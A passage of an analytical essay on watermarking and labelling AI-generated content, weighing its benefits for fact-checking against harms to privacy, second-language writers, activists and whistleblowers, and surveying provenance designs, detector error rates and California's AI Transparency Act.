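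They have a good practical reason, because translation software makes mistakes. Taubenheim mentions a retracted paper that called breast cancer "bosom peril". That was probably fraud, but an honest author could overlook such an error. A doctor who relies on a translated paper should know that the wording may be wrong even if the research is sound. A note that Claude translated the paper from Portuguese and that the author checked the result would help him see what to look out for, whereas a watermark would show only that Claude was probably involved.

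Disclosing language help need not be shameful. Lepp and Smith point out that Bruno Latour, a French scholar of science, opened his 1987 book *Science in Action* by thanking friends for revising his English. Publishers routinely name the translators of novels, and readers don't think less of the novelists. The stigma comes from what people currently believe about AI users, and the Duke experiments show that people judge help from a colleague less harshly than help from AI.

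Being entitled to know whether AI was used also doesn't settle what someone may do with the answer. A reader who dislikes AI can put down a novel for that reason or any other, since she owes the author nothing. An employer, a journal editor or an examiner has power over the writer and should judge her by standards relevant to the decision. If the biologist's results are correct and her English is clear, the editor may ask how she produced the translation, but he has no good reason to trust her experiments less.

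### When unaided writing is what counts

AI help is directly relevant in a language examination. A university asks for a TOEFL score to find out how well an applicant writes English without help, and an essay that a chatbot translated doesn't show that. If an examiner could be sure that such an essay carried a watermark, rejecting it would be fair, even though the rule affects only people who are still learning English. It would also be fair to reject homework that a student of Spanish had a chatbot translate, because she skipped the exercise that was meant to teach her.

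Most writing has a purpose other than showing how well someone writes without help. A regulator who receives a complaint about a dangerous factory needs to know whether the complaint is true. A history teacher usually wants to know whether a student understands the causes of a war, and can judge that from a translated essay if the argument is the student's own.

British equality law makes a similar distinction for disabled students. Universities don't have to change a competence standard, meaning the knowledge or skill that a course certifies, but they do have to adjust the way they test it. In 2024 the High Court upheld a ruling that the University of Bristol had failed to adjust oral assessments for Natasha Abrahart, a physics student with severe social anxiety. The reasoning in the case could also apply to writing aids, although the case didn't involve AI. Writing fluent paragraphs without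 help may be only a way for physics students to show what they know, but it is much closer to the skill that a copy-editing course certifies.

Job applications are harder to classify, because whether it is fair to reject someone for using AI depends on the job. A warehouse that rejects a packer because a chatbot translated his cover letter is judging him on a skill he will rarely need. A press officer will have to write statements alone and at short notice, so the letter is a sample of the work, and the employer can reasonably ask for one written without AI. Stating this in the advertisement would be fairer than testing the letters afterwards, because applicants would know the rule when deciding what help to use.

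An institution can check its rule by asking whether it would object to the same help from a human translator or editor. The TOEFL examiner would object, so a watermark is relevant to her decision. A journal that recommends human language editing would not, so it would need another reason to treat AI help differently, such as the risk of mistranslation or a duty to keep unpublished data away from outside companies. Those reasons could justify checking the translation or restricting which tools authors use, but not a lower opinion of the author.

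## What marking achieves and for whom

Knowing where a picture of a senator on life support came from is nearly enough to decide whether to believe it, because if an AI model made it, the scene almost certainly never happened. A journal editor, by contrast, can judge a biologist's results without knowing who chose her English words.

A fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support appeared on X on 7 July 2026. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) reports that an online detector found a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools in it. Five days later, a new photograph showed McConnell in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, and people on X called that one AI-generated too. They seem to have been wrong. *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) reports that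 several forensic experts found no evidence of AI generation. A watermark test could show that the first picture was AI-generated, but it couldn't show that the second was real, because a picture without a watermark may come from an AI tool that doesn't add one.

### What fact-checkers get from marks

Google had put SynthID marks in more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). The fact-checking site Snopes uses SynthID in practically all its stories debunking fake images, but advises against relying on it alone.

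Some of these fakes had already fooled news organisations, whose editors could have tested them for the SynthID mark before publishing. Taiwanese media ran a picture of the captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in his cell two months after it first appeared. Annie Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking group, found the mark in the copies the media had used. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* describes how major British outlets published SynthID-marked pictures of an earthquake in Afghanistan.

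Schenk (2026) writes in *Warning* that a positive result from a detector is a very strong indicator of AI use, but checkers need the right detector. In July, Google's chatbot Gemini recognised only Google's own marks, so a checker had to use OpenAI's site to check a suspected OpenAI picture. That site accepts still images and audio but not video, according to the European Broadcasting Union's publication EBU Spotlight.

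Schenk also found a fault in Gemini. When he uploaded a second file in the same chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first, so it reported a genuine clip as AI-made if it followed a fake one. Google fixed this in July 2026, but before then anyone checking several videos in one chat could have dismissed a real one.

These cases show that marks are useful in fact-checking, but not how many fakes carry a mark or how many false stories a test has stopped. NIST cautioned in 2024 that researchers had not yet fully examined how well many such techniques work, and that none was a complete solution on its own.

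### Activists as targets of fakes

Fakes can also hurt the people whom marks can expose. In January 2026 the Homeland Security secretary posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with her in tears.

*Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how reporters at The Intercept tested the White House picture with Gemini. Gemini's first answer was that the picture had a SynthID mark, its second was that the picture was an authentic photograph, and its third was that Google's AI had not made it. Google couldn't explain the discrepancy. Better evidence came from the earlier photograph and from the pictured woman's lawyer, who had been at the scene and said she wasn't crying. A reliable mark would help an activist much more if someone generated a picture of her from scratch,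 because she would have no original to show.

Activists also need protection from the opposite lie, that their genuine footage is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested the effect of such a claim with a staged video of an official admitting to a bribe. Of 39 people who watched the real recording without a warning, 90% judged him guilty because of it. Of 38 who were first told falsely that it was a deepfake, 66% did. Both groups were small, and a similar false warning had no significant effect in a later experiment with a different video. Still, a government that gets a real video of police violence labelled as fake may persuade some viewers to ignore it.

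Marking a video as AI-edited can make it easier to dismiss, even when the edit only protects the people in it. Suppose an activist uses an AI tool to blur protesters' faces and the tool marks the file. The police can then truthfully point out that the video carries an AI mark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends showing viewers which part of a picture changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. Showing which part changed would help the activist a great deal, but the thumbnail could reveal the faces she had blurred.

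### Proving that footage is real

Young and colleagues think attention will move from catching fakes to certifying real recordings. They examined signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints together. Attacks and errors can produce 60 combinations of test results, and only 20 of these justify high confidence in a file's origin. In all 20, either the file still has a valid signed record that matches its content, or a watermark leads to a stored copy of such a record.

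Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the study acknowledges limits. For the 20 combinations, it assumes that a secure online service signed the file. An ordinary camera or phone working offline can't offer the same assurance unless it has special protected hardware. A witness filming soldiers on a cheap phone during an internet shutdown is therefore unlikely to benefit. Young and colleagues also expect that viewers may grow more sceptical of unsigned clips like hers as signing spreads.

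If she can sign, the record may help a court, but it proves less than people may assume. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signed history can be authentic and still omit an event that matters. For example, a signed clip of a policeman hitting a man doesn't show what happened in the minute before the camera started. In WITNESS's scenario about the rights group, a hostile government searches the same stored records that make verification more robust.

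### How often platforms pass the mark on

Most people never run a detector. They see a label only if a platform reads the mark and displays one.

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication on digital deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Results depended heavily on the combination of tool and platform. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

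The most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), used 17 files from ten AI tools, and 15 of the files carried a machine-readable signal. The researchers uploaded the files to four platforms on 21 September. A day later, Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, for a total of 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Some Instagram and YouTube labels appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

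When the researchers downloaded the posts again, the platforms had removed most of the original signals, but those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers look for generally survived. So a fact-checker who finds a clip on TikTok can often still test it, although its Content Credentials may be gone. Removing metadata can also protect the filmmaker whose software put her name in it, at least from people who see only the uploaded copy.

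Labels were less common on the subjects where they mattered most. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected posts using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and found 43 deepfakes in a sample of 400. Only 14 (33%) carried the platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. The researchers counted only fakes they could recognise, so the figure may leave out the most convincing ones.

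### Whether labels change what people believe

The evidence differs by medium. For images, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025) showed Americans real social media posts with misleading AI pictures, with or without a label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025) also included true claims and human-made pictures, which shows how labels affect posts that aren't fake. For video, Clark and Lewandowsky used deepfakes of the bribery confession and of a vegan influencer admitting she had eaten meat.

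| Medium | People | Without a label or warning | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading AI images, two experiments | 7,579 | Baseline | Belief 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations lower |
| False claims with AI images | 1,354 in the whole study | 82.1% judged correctly | 84.9% judged correctly |
| Fake bribery confession | 71 in these two groups | 86.5% relied on the video | 47.1% relied on it |
| Fake confession by an influencer | 106 in these two groups | 87.5% relied on the video | 56.0% relied on it |

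The effect for images is modest. A drop of 0.25 standard deviations puts the average person who saw a label at about the 40th percentile of belief among those who saw none. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 and hardly changed whether people said they would share a post. In the second experiment, a label that also warned that the picture could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Software that reads a watermark can justify the plain label, but somebody usually has to check the claim to justify the stronger one.

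Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with a labelled AI picture, and more willing to believe false claims that came with an ordinary photograph. People seemed to judge the claim by the label. Overall, those who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Greater belief in false claims with ordinary photographs is a danger for activists, because propagandists can put a false caption on a real photograph and no AI label will appear.

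Video warnings had more effect, yet about half the viewers still relied on a confession they had been told was fake, including some who said they believed the warning. The scenario was fictional, so a few may have been playing along. Viewers were also told outright, before the video, that it was a deepfake, which is a far more forceful warning than a small tag in the corner.

Under the generous assumptions that platform labels work as well as these warnings and appear on a third of political deepfakes, the share of viewers who rely on a fake would fall from about 87% to about 75%. Better labelling by platforms could roughly triple that benefit without adding any information to the mark.

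Text labels inform readers but do little to protect them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that people rated labelled text as less accurate but that the label otherwise had limited effects. PsyPost reports on another experiment, using messages about public policy, in which 92% of readers believed the label but the messages were just as persuasive with it as without it. Disclosure also lowers people's opinion of the writer, so a label can penalise an honest author without making a bad argument any less persuasive.

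### Voices and training data

NIST warns that criminals can use cloned voices to fool identity checks or to talk people into transferring money. None of the experiments above tested voice-only content, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not audit labels for synthetic sound. The benefit of marking cloned voices is therefore plausible but largely unmeasured. A bank could test a recorded call for a watermark after a theft, but a grandmother who hears her grandson's cloned voice needs the warning during the call. That requires software in her phone or at the phone company to listen for marks, which would itself reduce her privacy.

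A company can use its own watermark key to filter its models' old output out of the internet text it uses to train new ones. This helps because a model that learns from too much AI output can inherit earlier mistakes and lose variety. If 100,000 of a million documents are marked, a filter with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would remove 80,000 marked documents and 9,000 unmarked ones. That error rate would be unacceptable for checking students' work at a university, but it does little harm here because nobody's reputation depends on the result. The company also doesn't need to give outsiders a detector or put a user's name in the mark.

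The filter would discard a translated essay by a Portuguese nurse along with machine-written spam, so future models could still learn less from second-language writers who publish through translation.

Text is otherwise poorly suited to marking. Young and colleagues focus on images, audio and video, partly because signed metadata works in only a few text formats, such as PDFs and Office documents, and text watermarks are unreliable in short or reworded passages.

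### Who keeps the mark

The strongest objection to marking is that it mostly marks content from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Someone determined to deceive can choose a model that adds no mark, or remove the mark. Ordinary users have no reason to do either and often don't know the mark is there. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as those working for states, to defeat all three methods in their study.

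Suppose people upload 10,000 realistic AI videos, 100 of which are meant to deceive. If a readable mark survives on 80% of the honest videos but only 20% of the deceptive ones, then 7,920 honest and 20 deceptive videos carry it. A marked video has about a 0.25% chance of being deceptive, compared with about 4% (80 in 2,060) for an unmarked AI video. Among AI videos, the mark would therefore be a sign of honesty, although viewers tend to see it as a reason for distrust.

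This works against dissidents in particular. An activist who blurs faces before posting probably doesn't have the staff that a propaganda agency can use to keep its fakes free of marks.

The objection doesn't make marking useless, because many people who spread fakes are careless. Whoever made the McConnell picture left the watermark in. In the example, the mark would still catch 20 deceptive videos. If each reached 160,000 views, the median for deepfakes in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, they would have 3.2 million labelled views in total. Avoiding marks also takes some effort and knowledge, which may put off a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate even if it doesn't stop an intelligence service. Microsoft's researchers considered this deterrent effect and whether marks help platforms block harmful content. They expected the benefit to vary by type of harm and to be low for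 some, but gave no figures.

The reply is more convincing for pictures than for text. A fake photograph deceives because people take it for a record of an event, and finding the mark corrects that impression. A lie in an email is false whether a person or an AI wrote it, so finding a watermark doesn't refute it, and many honest emails carry the same watermark.

### A video, a job application and a complaint

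The balance depends less on the technology than on what the reader needs to know and what the maker stands to lose.

| Content | What an AI mark tells the reader | Who may pay for it | Facts that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic video of a politician | The event probably never happened | A satirist or dissident, if the mark leads to her | Whether the mark survives, whether platforms show it, whether it identifies the maker |
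| Translated job application | AI chose many of the English words | The applicant | Whether the job requires writing English unaided |
| Anonymous complaint | AI helped with the wording | The complainant | Who can test it, how many colleagues use the tool, whether an inspector can check the claim |

The best case for marking is a fake hospital video about President Trump that circulated on Facebook in April 2026. PolitiFact found a SynthID mark in it. A sign in the video also had gibberish lettering, but later models will make fewer such mistakes, so marks will matter more. Marking can't undo all the damage. PsyPost describes research in which fake videos harmed politicians' reputations even though viewers largely recognized them as fake. But marking does little harm as long as the mark identifies only the model. A satirist who mocks a dictator loses little if viewers learn that her video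 is AI-made, since she probably wants them to get the joke. She could go to prison, though, if the file contains her name. The benefit therefore justifies a mark that identifies the tool, and it would not be much greater if the mark also identified the user.

A mark on a translated job application shows that AI was used, which most employers don't need to know. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises two inferences: that a model involved in producing a text is its author, and that an AI label is a reason to doubt the text's accuracy or honesty. An employer who makes both will suspect that a nurse who used a chatbot to translate her letter has invented her experience. If 10% of applicants invent experience, and honest and dishonest applicants use chatbots equally often, then 10% of marked letters contain inventions, the same share as among all letters. The employer would learn far more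 by calling her last hospital. Even for a press officer, whose English does matter, a short supervised writing test would be better evidence than the mark.

The balance of benefit and harm is worst for the anonymous complaint. *PP-Mark* (2026), which proposes a publicly verifiable watermark for images, acknowledges that stronger verification tools may make content easier to trace where anonymity matters. A regulator has some reason to test complaints for a mark, because a chatbot can produce hundreds of false ones in an afternoon. But a true complaint that a frightened worker had a chatbot translate would carry the same mark. An inspector can find out whether a storage tank is leaking by visiting the factory. At worst he wastes a day, while the worker could lose her job if her employer gets the text tested. That risk is much smaller if the regulator never passes on her text or if, as in one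 version of the 400-person office, most of the staff use the same chatbot.

But if she attaches a photograph of a cracked valve to the complaint, the regulator has good reason to ask whether an AI model made it, and a signed record from her camera could help show that it's real. That record might also show that somebody photographed the valve at 3:40 on a Tuesday morning, when only four people were on shift. She may be safer telling the inspector where the valve is instead of sending the photograph.

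## Designs and rules that reduce the harm

The worker could send the photograph of a cracked valve more safely if the file proved that a camera took it recently without giving the exact minute. Researchers have built prototypes that come close to this, and some phones already include simpler protections. These designs protect people only from identification, so reducing the other two harms depends mainly on rules for the schools, employers and others who act on a mark.

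### Keeping people out of the mark

A mark that contains nothing about a person can't reveal who they are. Anthropic says its text watermark contains no such information. The drawback is that nobody can trace a scammer from the watermark alone, although the company's chat records may still make that possible.

WITNESS's *Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) applies the same idea to pictures and video. Viewers need to know how AI contributed to a picture, which doesn't require naming the person who used it. WITNESS would record the software, the model, its version and possibly the date and time, but leave out the maker's country.

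When California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, it required marks on AI-generated images, video and audio to include a unique identifier where feasible, along with the provider, the system and the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), which analyses a bill to amend the Act. The identifier doesn't name anyone, but if a provider recorded which account received each one, a court order could link it to a person's name, much as printer makers matched serial numbers to customers.

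The California AI Transparency Act requires a provider's detection tool to report which system made a file while withholding personal data, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The June 2026 version of SB 1000 let a tool display such data only if the person concerned had expressly agreed to include it. Neither rule would fully protect the filmmaker whose software added her name, because anyone could still read her name in another program that displays Content Credentials.

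Turning the identity assertion off by default would protect her in every program. C2PA (2024) recommends that creators opt in and see a preview of the information before the software signs it, but software makers can ignore this advice. Artists who want credit would have to switch the feature on, which seems a small burden. The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones already attaches credentials without a name to every JPEG photo. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes this design as "verifiable, not personally identifiable".

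In *Provenance Without Surveillance*, three Meta engineers, Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi (2026), call provenance "inherently dual-use" and propose controls that go beyond default settings to cover the whole system: collecting less data, disclosing it selectively, and limiting how long a company keeps it and who can see it. They also distinguish fully synthetic content from AI edits to people's own footage. When an activist uses AI to blur faces in a video, the file may already include where, when and on what device it was filmed, which a picture generated from scratch would not. Software could therefore apply its strictest privacy settings to edited footage. The engineers presented this framework at a conference, which doesn't commit Meta to using it on Facebook or Instagram.

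### Hiding a detail and keeping the proof

Redaction can also make people harder to identify. A camera's signature covers a list of hashes, one for each entry in the photo's record, so a photographer can delete her location without breaking the signature if she leaves its hash on the list. The deletion goes into an "update manifest", C2PA's term for a new record of changes that don't affect the picture itself. A C2PA programming library already supports this, and its documentation, Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, includes an example of an entry redacted because it contains personal information.

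The hash left behind after an entry is deleted can reveal what the entry contained. If the entry held only coordinates accurate to a metre, a city 20 kilometres square would have 400 million possible values. A computer could hash all of them in minutes and look for a match. Software can prevent this by adding random data to the entry before hashing it.

Deleting a location can remove evidence that a tribunal needs. It may need to know that a video of a shelled hospital came from the right region, even if it doesn't need the street. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes a way to replace the deleted entry with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a hidden value has some property without revealing the value. The photographer's software reads the signed location and creates a proof that it lies within, say, 300 kilometres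 of a named city. It then deletes the location, keeps its hash and adds the proof in an update manifest. The hash ties the proof to what the camera signed.

The proof never has to state the distance. It uses the quantity

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the city and the photograph, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. Since a grows with distance, it is enough to show that a is no larger than sin²(R/2E), where R is the chosen radius and E is the radius of the Earth. For 300 kilometres the limit is about 0.00055. A photograph taken two degrees due north of the city gives sin²(1°), or about 0.00030, so it passes, and the reader learns nothing else.

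Creating such a proof on a laptop took 0.64 seconds on average, and checking it took 0.22 seconds. At regional distances, approximating the formula caused an error of at most 214 metres in 99% of trials. Collomosse also works for Adobe, but the system is only a prototype, and C2PA has no standard entry type for these proofs.

The experiments covered distances, but a proof that a hidden time falls within the past month should be simpler. With such a proof, the worker's photograph would point to everyone on the site that month, not just the four people on shift at 3:40 on a Tuesday morning.

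A photographer would have to choose carefully what to prove, because separate proofs can be combined. If she shows that a picture was taken within 50 kilometres of one town, and later that it was taken within 50 kilometres of another town 90 kilometres away, it must have been taken where the two circles overlap, which is only about 4% of the area of either circle. A proof also doesn't make the camera's reading correct. C2PA says that readers have "only the Signer's good word" for a signed location.

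C2PA's guidance also describes encrypting an entry. A rights group could give the key only to a tribunal. The public then couldn't check that entry, and the group would have to protect the key from theft or seizure.

### Signing as a newsroom

An organisation can put its own name on a file instead of the source's. For example, a source sends her footage to a news agency, which checks it, removes the record of her camera and edits, and signs the published copy. C2PA generally advises against replacing a file's earlier records but accepts that a publisher may have reason to leave only its own details. Some newsrooms already have the certificates to do this. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of verified publishers that includes Agence France-Presse and Deutsche Welle.

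Readers then have to trust the agency instead of the camera. The agency may also know who the source is, so a court could order it to name her.

Small groups may find it hard to join IPTC's list of verified publishers. Under the rules that IPTC updated in November 2026, the company that issues the certificate must confirm that the organisation is registered in a supported jurisdiction. A group of exiles may have avoided registering for its own safety. The rules also exclude a certificate that one vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would make every customer a verified publisher. This helps prevent impersonation, but it also means that 50 small rights groups can't join with a shared signature that hides which of them made a file. IPTC calls its requirements potentially restrictive and expects them to change.

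### Proving membership without a name

A photographer may need protection even from her own agency, so that nobody can force it to identify her. Ordinary certificates can't provide this because the issuing authority can always recognise them later. Paquin points out that this is true even of the Pixel 10's one-use certificates. Phones request them without a user account, and Google's certificate service doesn't log network addresses, according to Lynch and Hanna. Cryptography keeps readers from identifying a Pixel owner, but her protection from Google depends partly on the company's logging policy.

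Paquin describes a stronger method based on a type of signature called BBS. For a photographer who belongs to a news agency's network, it would work as follows:

1. The agency checks who she is and signs a digital credential that contains, for example, her name, her member number and a statement that she is accredited.
2. When she publishes a picture, her software uses the credential to create a fresh proof. The proof reveals only that the agency accredited her. It is tied to the picture's hash, so nobody can move it to another picture.
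3. A reader's software checks the proof with the agency's public key. It confirms that someone with a genuine credential signed this picture and that nobody has changed it since.
4. For her next picture, the software creates a new proof. Neither readers nor the agency can tell from the two proofs that they came from the same member.

The C2PA standard doesn't support BBS signatures. Paquin's other method keeps ordinary certificates and adds a zero-knowledge proof afterwards. The proof shows that the file is unchanged, that the signer's certificate was valid and that a trusted authority issued it. It hides the serial number and everything else that would identify the certificate. Existing cameras could keep their keys, but current checking software can't read the result.

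| Method | Can readers link her pictures? | Can the issuer recognise her certificate? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate she makes herself | Yes | There is no issuer | Works with the current standard |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | In use on the Pixel 10 |
| BBS proof | No | No | Prototype that needs a change to the standard |
| Zero-knowledge proof added after signing | No | No | Prototype that current software can't check |

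The self-made certificate suits an artist who wants all her work to appear under one pseudonym. It can't prove that she belongs to anything.

Proof of membership hides a photographer only among members who could have taken the picture. If an agency has 500 accredited photographers but only three in the city where a protest took place, the anonymity set is three. The zero-knowledge method can enlarge the set by proving that one of several trusted authorities issued the certificate without revealing which one. If ten agencies each have three photographers in the city, the set grows to 30.

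The agency gives up some control over its members. If one of them signs a staged video, the agency can't tell from the proof whom to expel. That loss of control may also slow adoption in the case that would help whistleblowers most. Paquin imagines an employee who signs secret recordings with a company credential that the company can't trace, but few companies would want to issue such a credential.

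### Checking without leaving a record

Checking a file on the reader's own device keeps the reader out of the server logs described earlier. One reason to contact a server is to find out whether the issuer has cancelled a certificate. C2PA lets the signing software ask the issuer in advance and store the signed reply in the file. Readers then don't need to make that request, but the maker's request can leave a record instead.

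The Pixel 10 has a protected clock and signs its own timestamps, even offline. The phone therefore doesn't need to contact an outside timestamp service, which could learn when and where someone took a picture.

If a platform has stripped the credentials from a file, the reader's device can't check them locally and has to query a manifest store. A program could at least ask the reader before sending the query. C2PA recommends, but doesn't require, that these stores let creators delete their records or choose which ones the public can search.

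A text watermark is harder to check privately, because readers' devices would need the secret key to check it themselves. Anyone with the key could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. People therefore have to send text to a server to test it, and their privacy depends on limits to what the server's operator keeps.

California has such limits for its detection tools, which cover images, audio and video. Operators may not keep submitted files longer than necessary or collect personal information from users, except contact details they choose to leave with feedback, according to ETO AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). The industry group TechNet objected that tighter rules proposed in SB 1000 would restrict the data companies need to maintain and improve the tools. Losing that data would be a real drawback, because operators can use logs to spot someone who runs thousands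 of tests to learn how to defeat a detector.

### Before anyone acts on a flag

False positives do most of their harm when someone acts on them. Publishing error rates for different groups would help a university avoid detectors that often misjudge its students. The tests need not be large. If a detector flags none of 300 essays by dyslexic students, the university can be about 95% confident that the detector's false positive rate for similar essays is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 essays with none flagged. The testers would have to record which writers are dyslexic, but volunteers could provide this information anonymously.

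A minimum text length helps if the detector also uses a stricter threshold. OpenAI's published detection rates imply an average score of about 3.2 for marked passages of 200 tokens and 4.0 for passages of 400. If scores keep growing at that pace, they would reach about 5 at 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. With a threshold of 4, a detector would wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. It would catch one in five marked passages of 200 tokens, but about five in six of 800 tokens. Text proofread as lightly as in the earlier example would need to be 25,600 words long to reach an expected score of 4. Most short AI-written texts, however, would go undetected.

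Some detectors require a minimum length of text, but that hasn't always made them accurate enough. Turnitin, whose style-based detector many universities have used, raised its minimum from 150 to 300 words in 2023. OpenAI required 1,000 characters for the style-based detector it released in January 2023, but withdrew it that July because of low accuracy.

Some institutions have stopped using AI detectors. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to the company the year before and calculated that a 1% false-positive rate could have meant about 750 were wrongly flagged. However, teachers who judge by eye instead may make more errors than the detector did.

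An accused student also needs a way to contest the result. C2PA's harms assessment acknowledges that people may have no way to challenge a wrong or misleading result, and leaves the right of appeal to future guidance for platforms. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and people can often demand human review. However, a professor who reads a score and fails the student can say that a human made the decision. A useful rule would give the student the exact text tested, the score, the threshold and the detector's version, and let someone independent repeat the test. Such a rule would help students and employees much more than whistleblowers, who can't contest a result without revealing who they are.

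A ban on penalizing people based on a detector's result alone would require further evidence. At the university with 99 flagged essays, nine were wrongly flagged. Suppose each flagged student discusses the essay with a teacher, which clears 90% of the honest students and 20% of those who cheated. About one honest student and 72 who cheated would then face a penalty. The share of penalties given by mistake would fall from 9% to about 1%, but 18 students who cheated would escape punishment.

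These invented figures depend on honest students being able to explain themselves equally well. If severe anxiety or weak spoken English kept half of them from clearing themselves in the discussion, four or five of the nine would be punished. The university would have to offer these students another way to show their knowledge, such as supervised written questions.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that someone can feed a genuine picture into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. A government could do this to an activist's photograph and then use the watermark to claim that the photograph is AI-generated. Content Credentials can record that the system started from an uploaded picture, which a simple watermark can't show. A signed copy from before the watermark was added would be better evidence, if the activist could make one safely.

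### Labels for translated and corrected text

Graded labels address unfair treatment by distinguishing text that a model translated or corrected from text it wrote itself. A text watermark can't do this alone, because the English word choices don't show whether the model translated the woman's Portuguese letter or wrote an essay to order. But the chatbot's software has the letter, so it could use one watermark key for translations and another for new text, or issue a signed note stating that the model translated 400 words supplied by the user.

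Even an accurate label can mislead. A student could have one chatbot write her essay in Portuguese and another translate it, and the second would correctly label the result as a translation. A box that users tick themselves would be even easier to abuse. Suppose 100 students use a chatbot to translate essays they wrote themselves, and another 100 have a chatbot write theirs. If schools treat translations leniently, all 200 will want the translation label, and it will be misleading for half of them.

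A school could ask for the Portuguese original and test it too. If a chatbot with a watermark wrote the original, that text may carry its own mark. This check wouldn't catch a student who used an unmarked model, and it would require honest students to keep their drafts. Keeping a draft would be a bad idea for a whistleblower, because it is one more piece of evidence against her.

SB 1000 took some steps towards graded labels for images and sound. Its June version excluded "minor modifications" such as cropping, colour changes and removing background noise. Blurring a face was not on the list, so if an activist used AI to hide protesters' faces, her video would still get a mark. A later version, summarised by CalMatters, required the mark to record whether AI had created or altered the content. That would let her show that AI had altered her video rather than created it.

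Google takes another approach on the Pixel 10, where ordinary photographs carry a record of how the phone made them. Lynch and Hanna argue that if only AI content has labels, people wrongly assume everything else is free of AI. The drawback is again distrust of unsigned footage. WITNESS warns that a citizen journalist who leaves out the record for safety could lose credibility while a foreign state broadcaster gains it by signing unreliable reports.

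### Exemptions for speech aids

The dispute over SB 1000 shows how hard it is to exempt assistive use. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, pointed out that people with conditions such as cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech. Marking their recordings as AI-generated could disclose a disability and suggest that the words weren't their own. The group asked for an exemption for assistive audio technology.

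Senator Becker, the bill's author, feared that bad actors would use an exemption to avoid marking, so he instead added a requirement that the mark state whether the system was "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". This answers the first complaint but makes the second worse, because anyone who checks a recording with that entry can learn that the speaker probably has a disability.

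The later version summarised by CalMatters delayed the Act for these systems and penalised companies that falsely claimed their products qualified. That version is better for the speakers, at least during the delay. It is also harder to abuse than a category that users declare themselves, because officials can investigate one company's claim about a product more easily than claims from millions of individual users. A fraudster could still use a genuine speech aid to make a fake recording.

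The definition also leaves out many disabled people. A general chatbot isn't designed primarily as assistive technology, even if a dyslexic student uses it only for that purpose. If a law that covered text used this definition, essays she wrote with the chatbot would be marked, while the output of a specialised writing aid would not.

### Limits on hiring and education

Neither labels nor exemptions will help the nurse with the translated cover letter if the hospital rejects every applicant whose letter contains a mark. A rule could allow employers to test applications only when the job requires unaided writing and the advertisement says so. It would also need to require employers to tell applicants about a positive test, since applicants who don't know why they were rejected can't complain about it.

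AI companies can enforce part of this by refusing employers access to their text detectors, but they can't control style-based detectors, which employers can buy. Employers would lose a quick way to discard mass-produced applications.

Schools could adopt the general permission described earlier for help with spelling and phrasing, except in courses that assess those skills. Most academic publishers already allow similar help if authors disclose it. However, schools would learn less about how well their pupils write unaided.

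### Which content should carry a mark

Some critics want marking to be narrow. According to MediaNama's *AI Content Detection Tools Like Watermarking Might Risk Personal Privacy* (2025), the consumer group CUTS warns that tracking everybody risks "treating all users as potential offenders". It proposes matching oversight to the risk and reserving the strictest rules for synthetic media made without the consent of the person shown. WITNESS accepts that the law may require metadata on AI content in some cases, but thinks that recording the history of content made without AI should always be optional. Access Now would leave the choice to the user.

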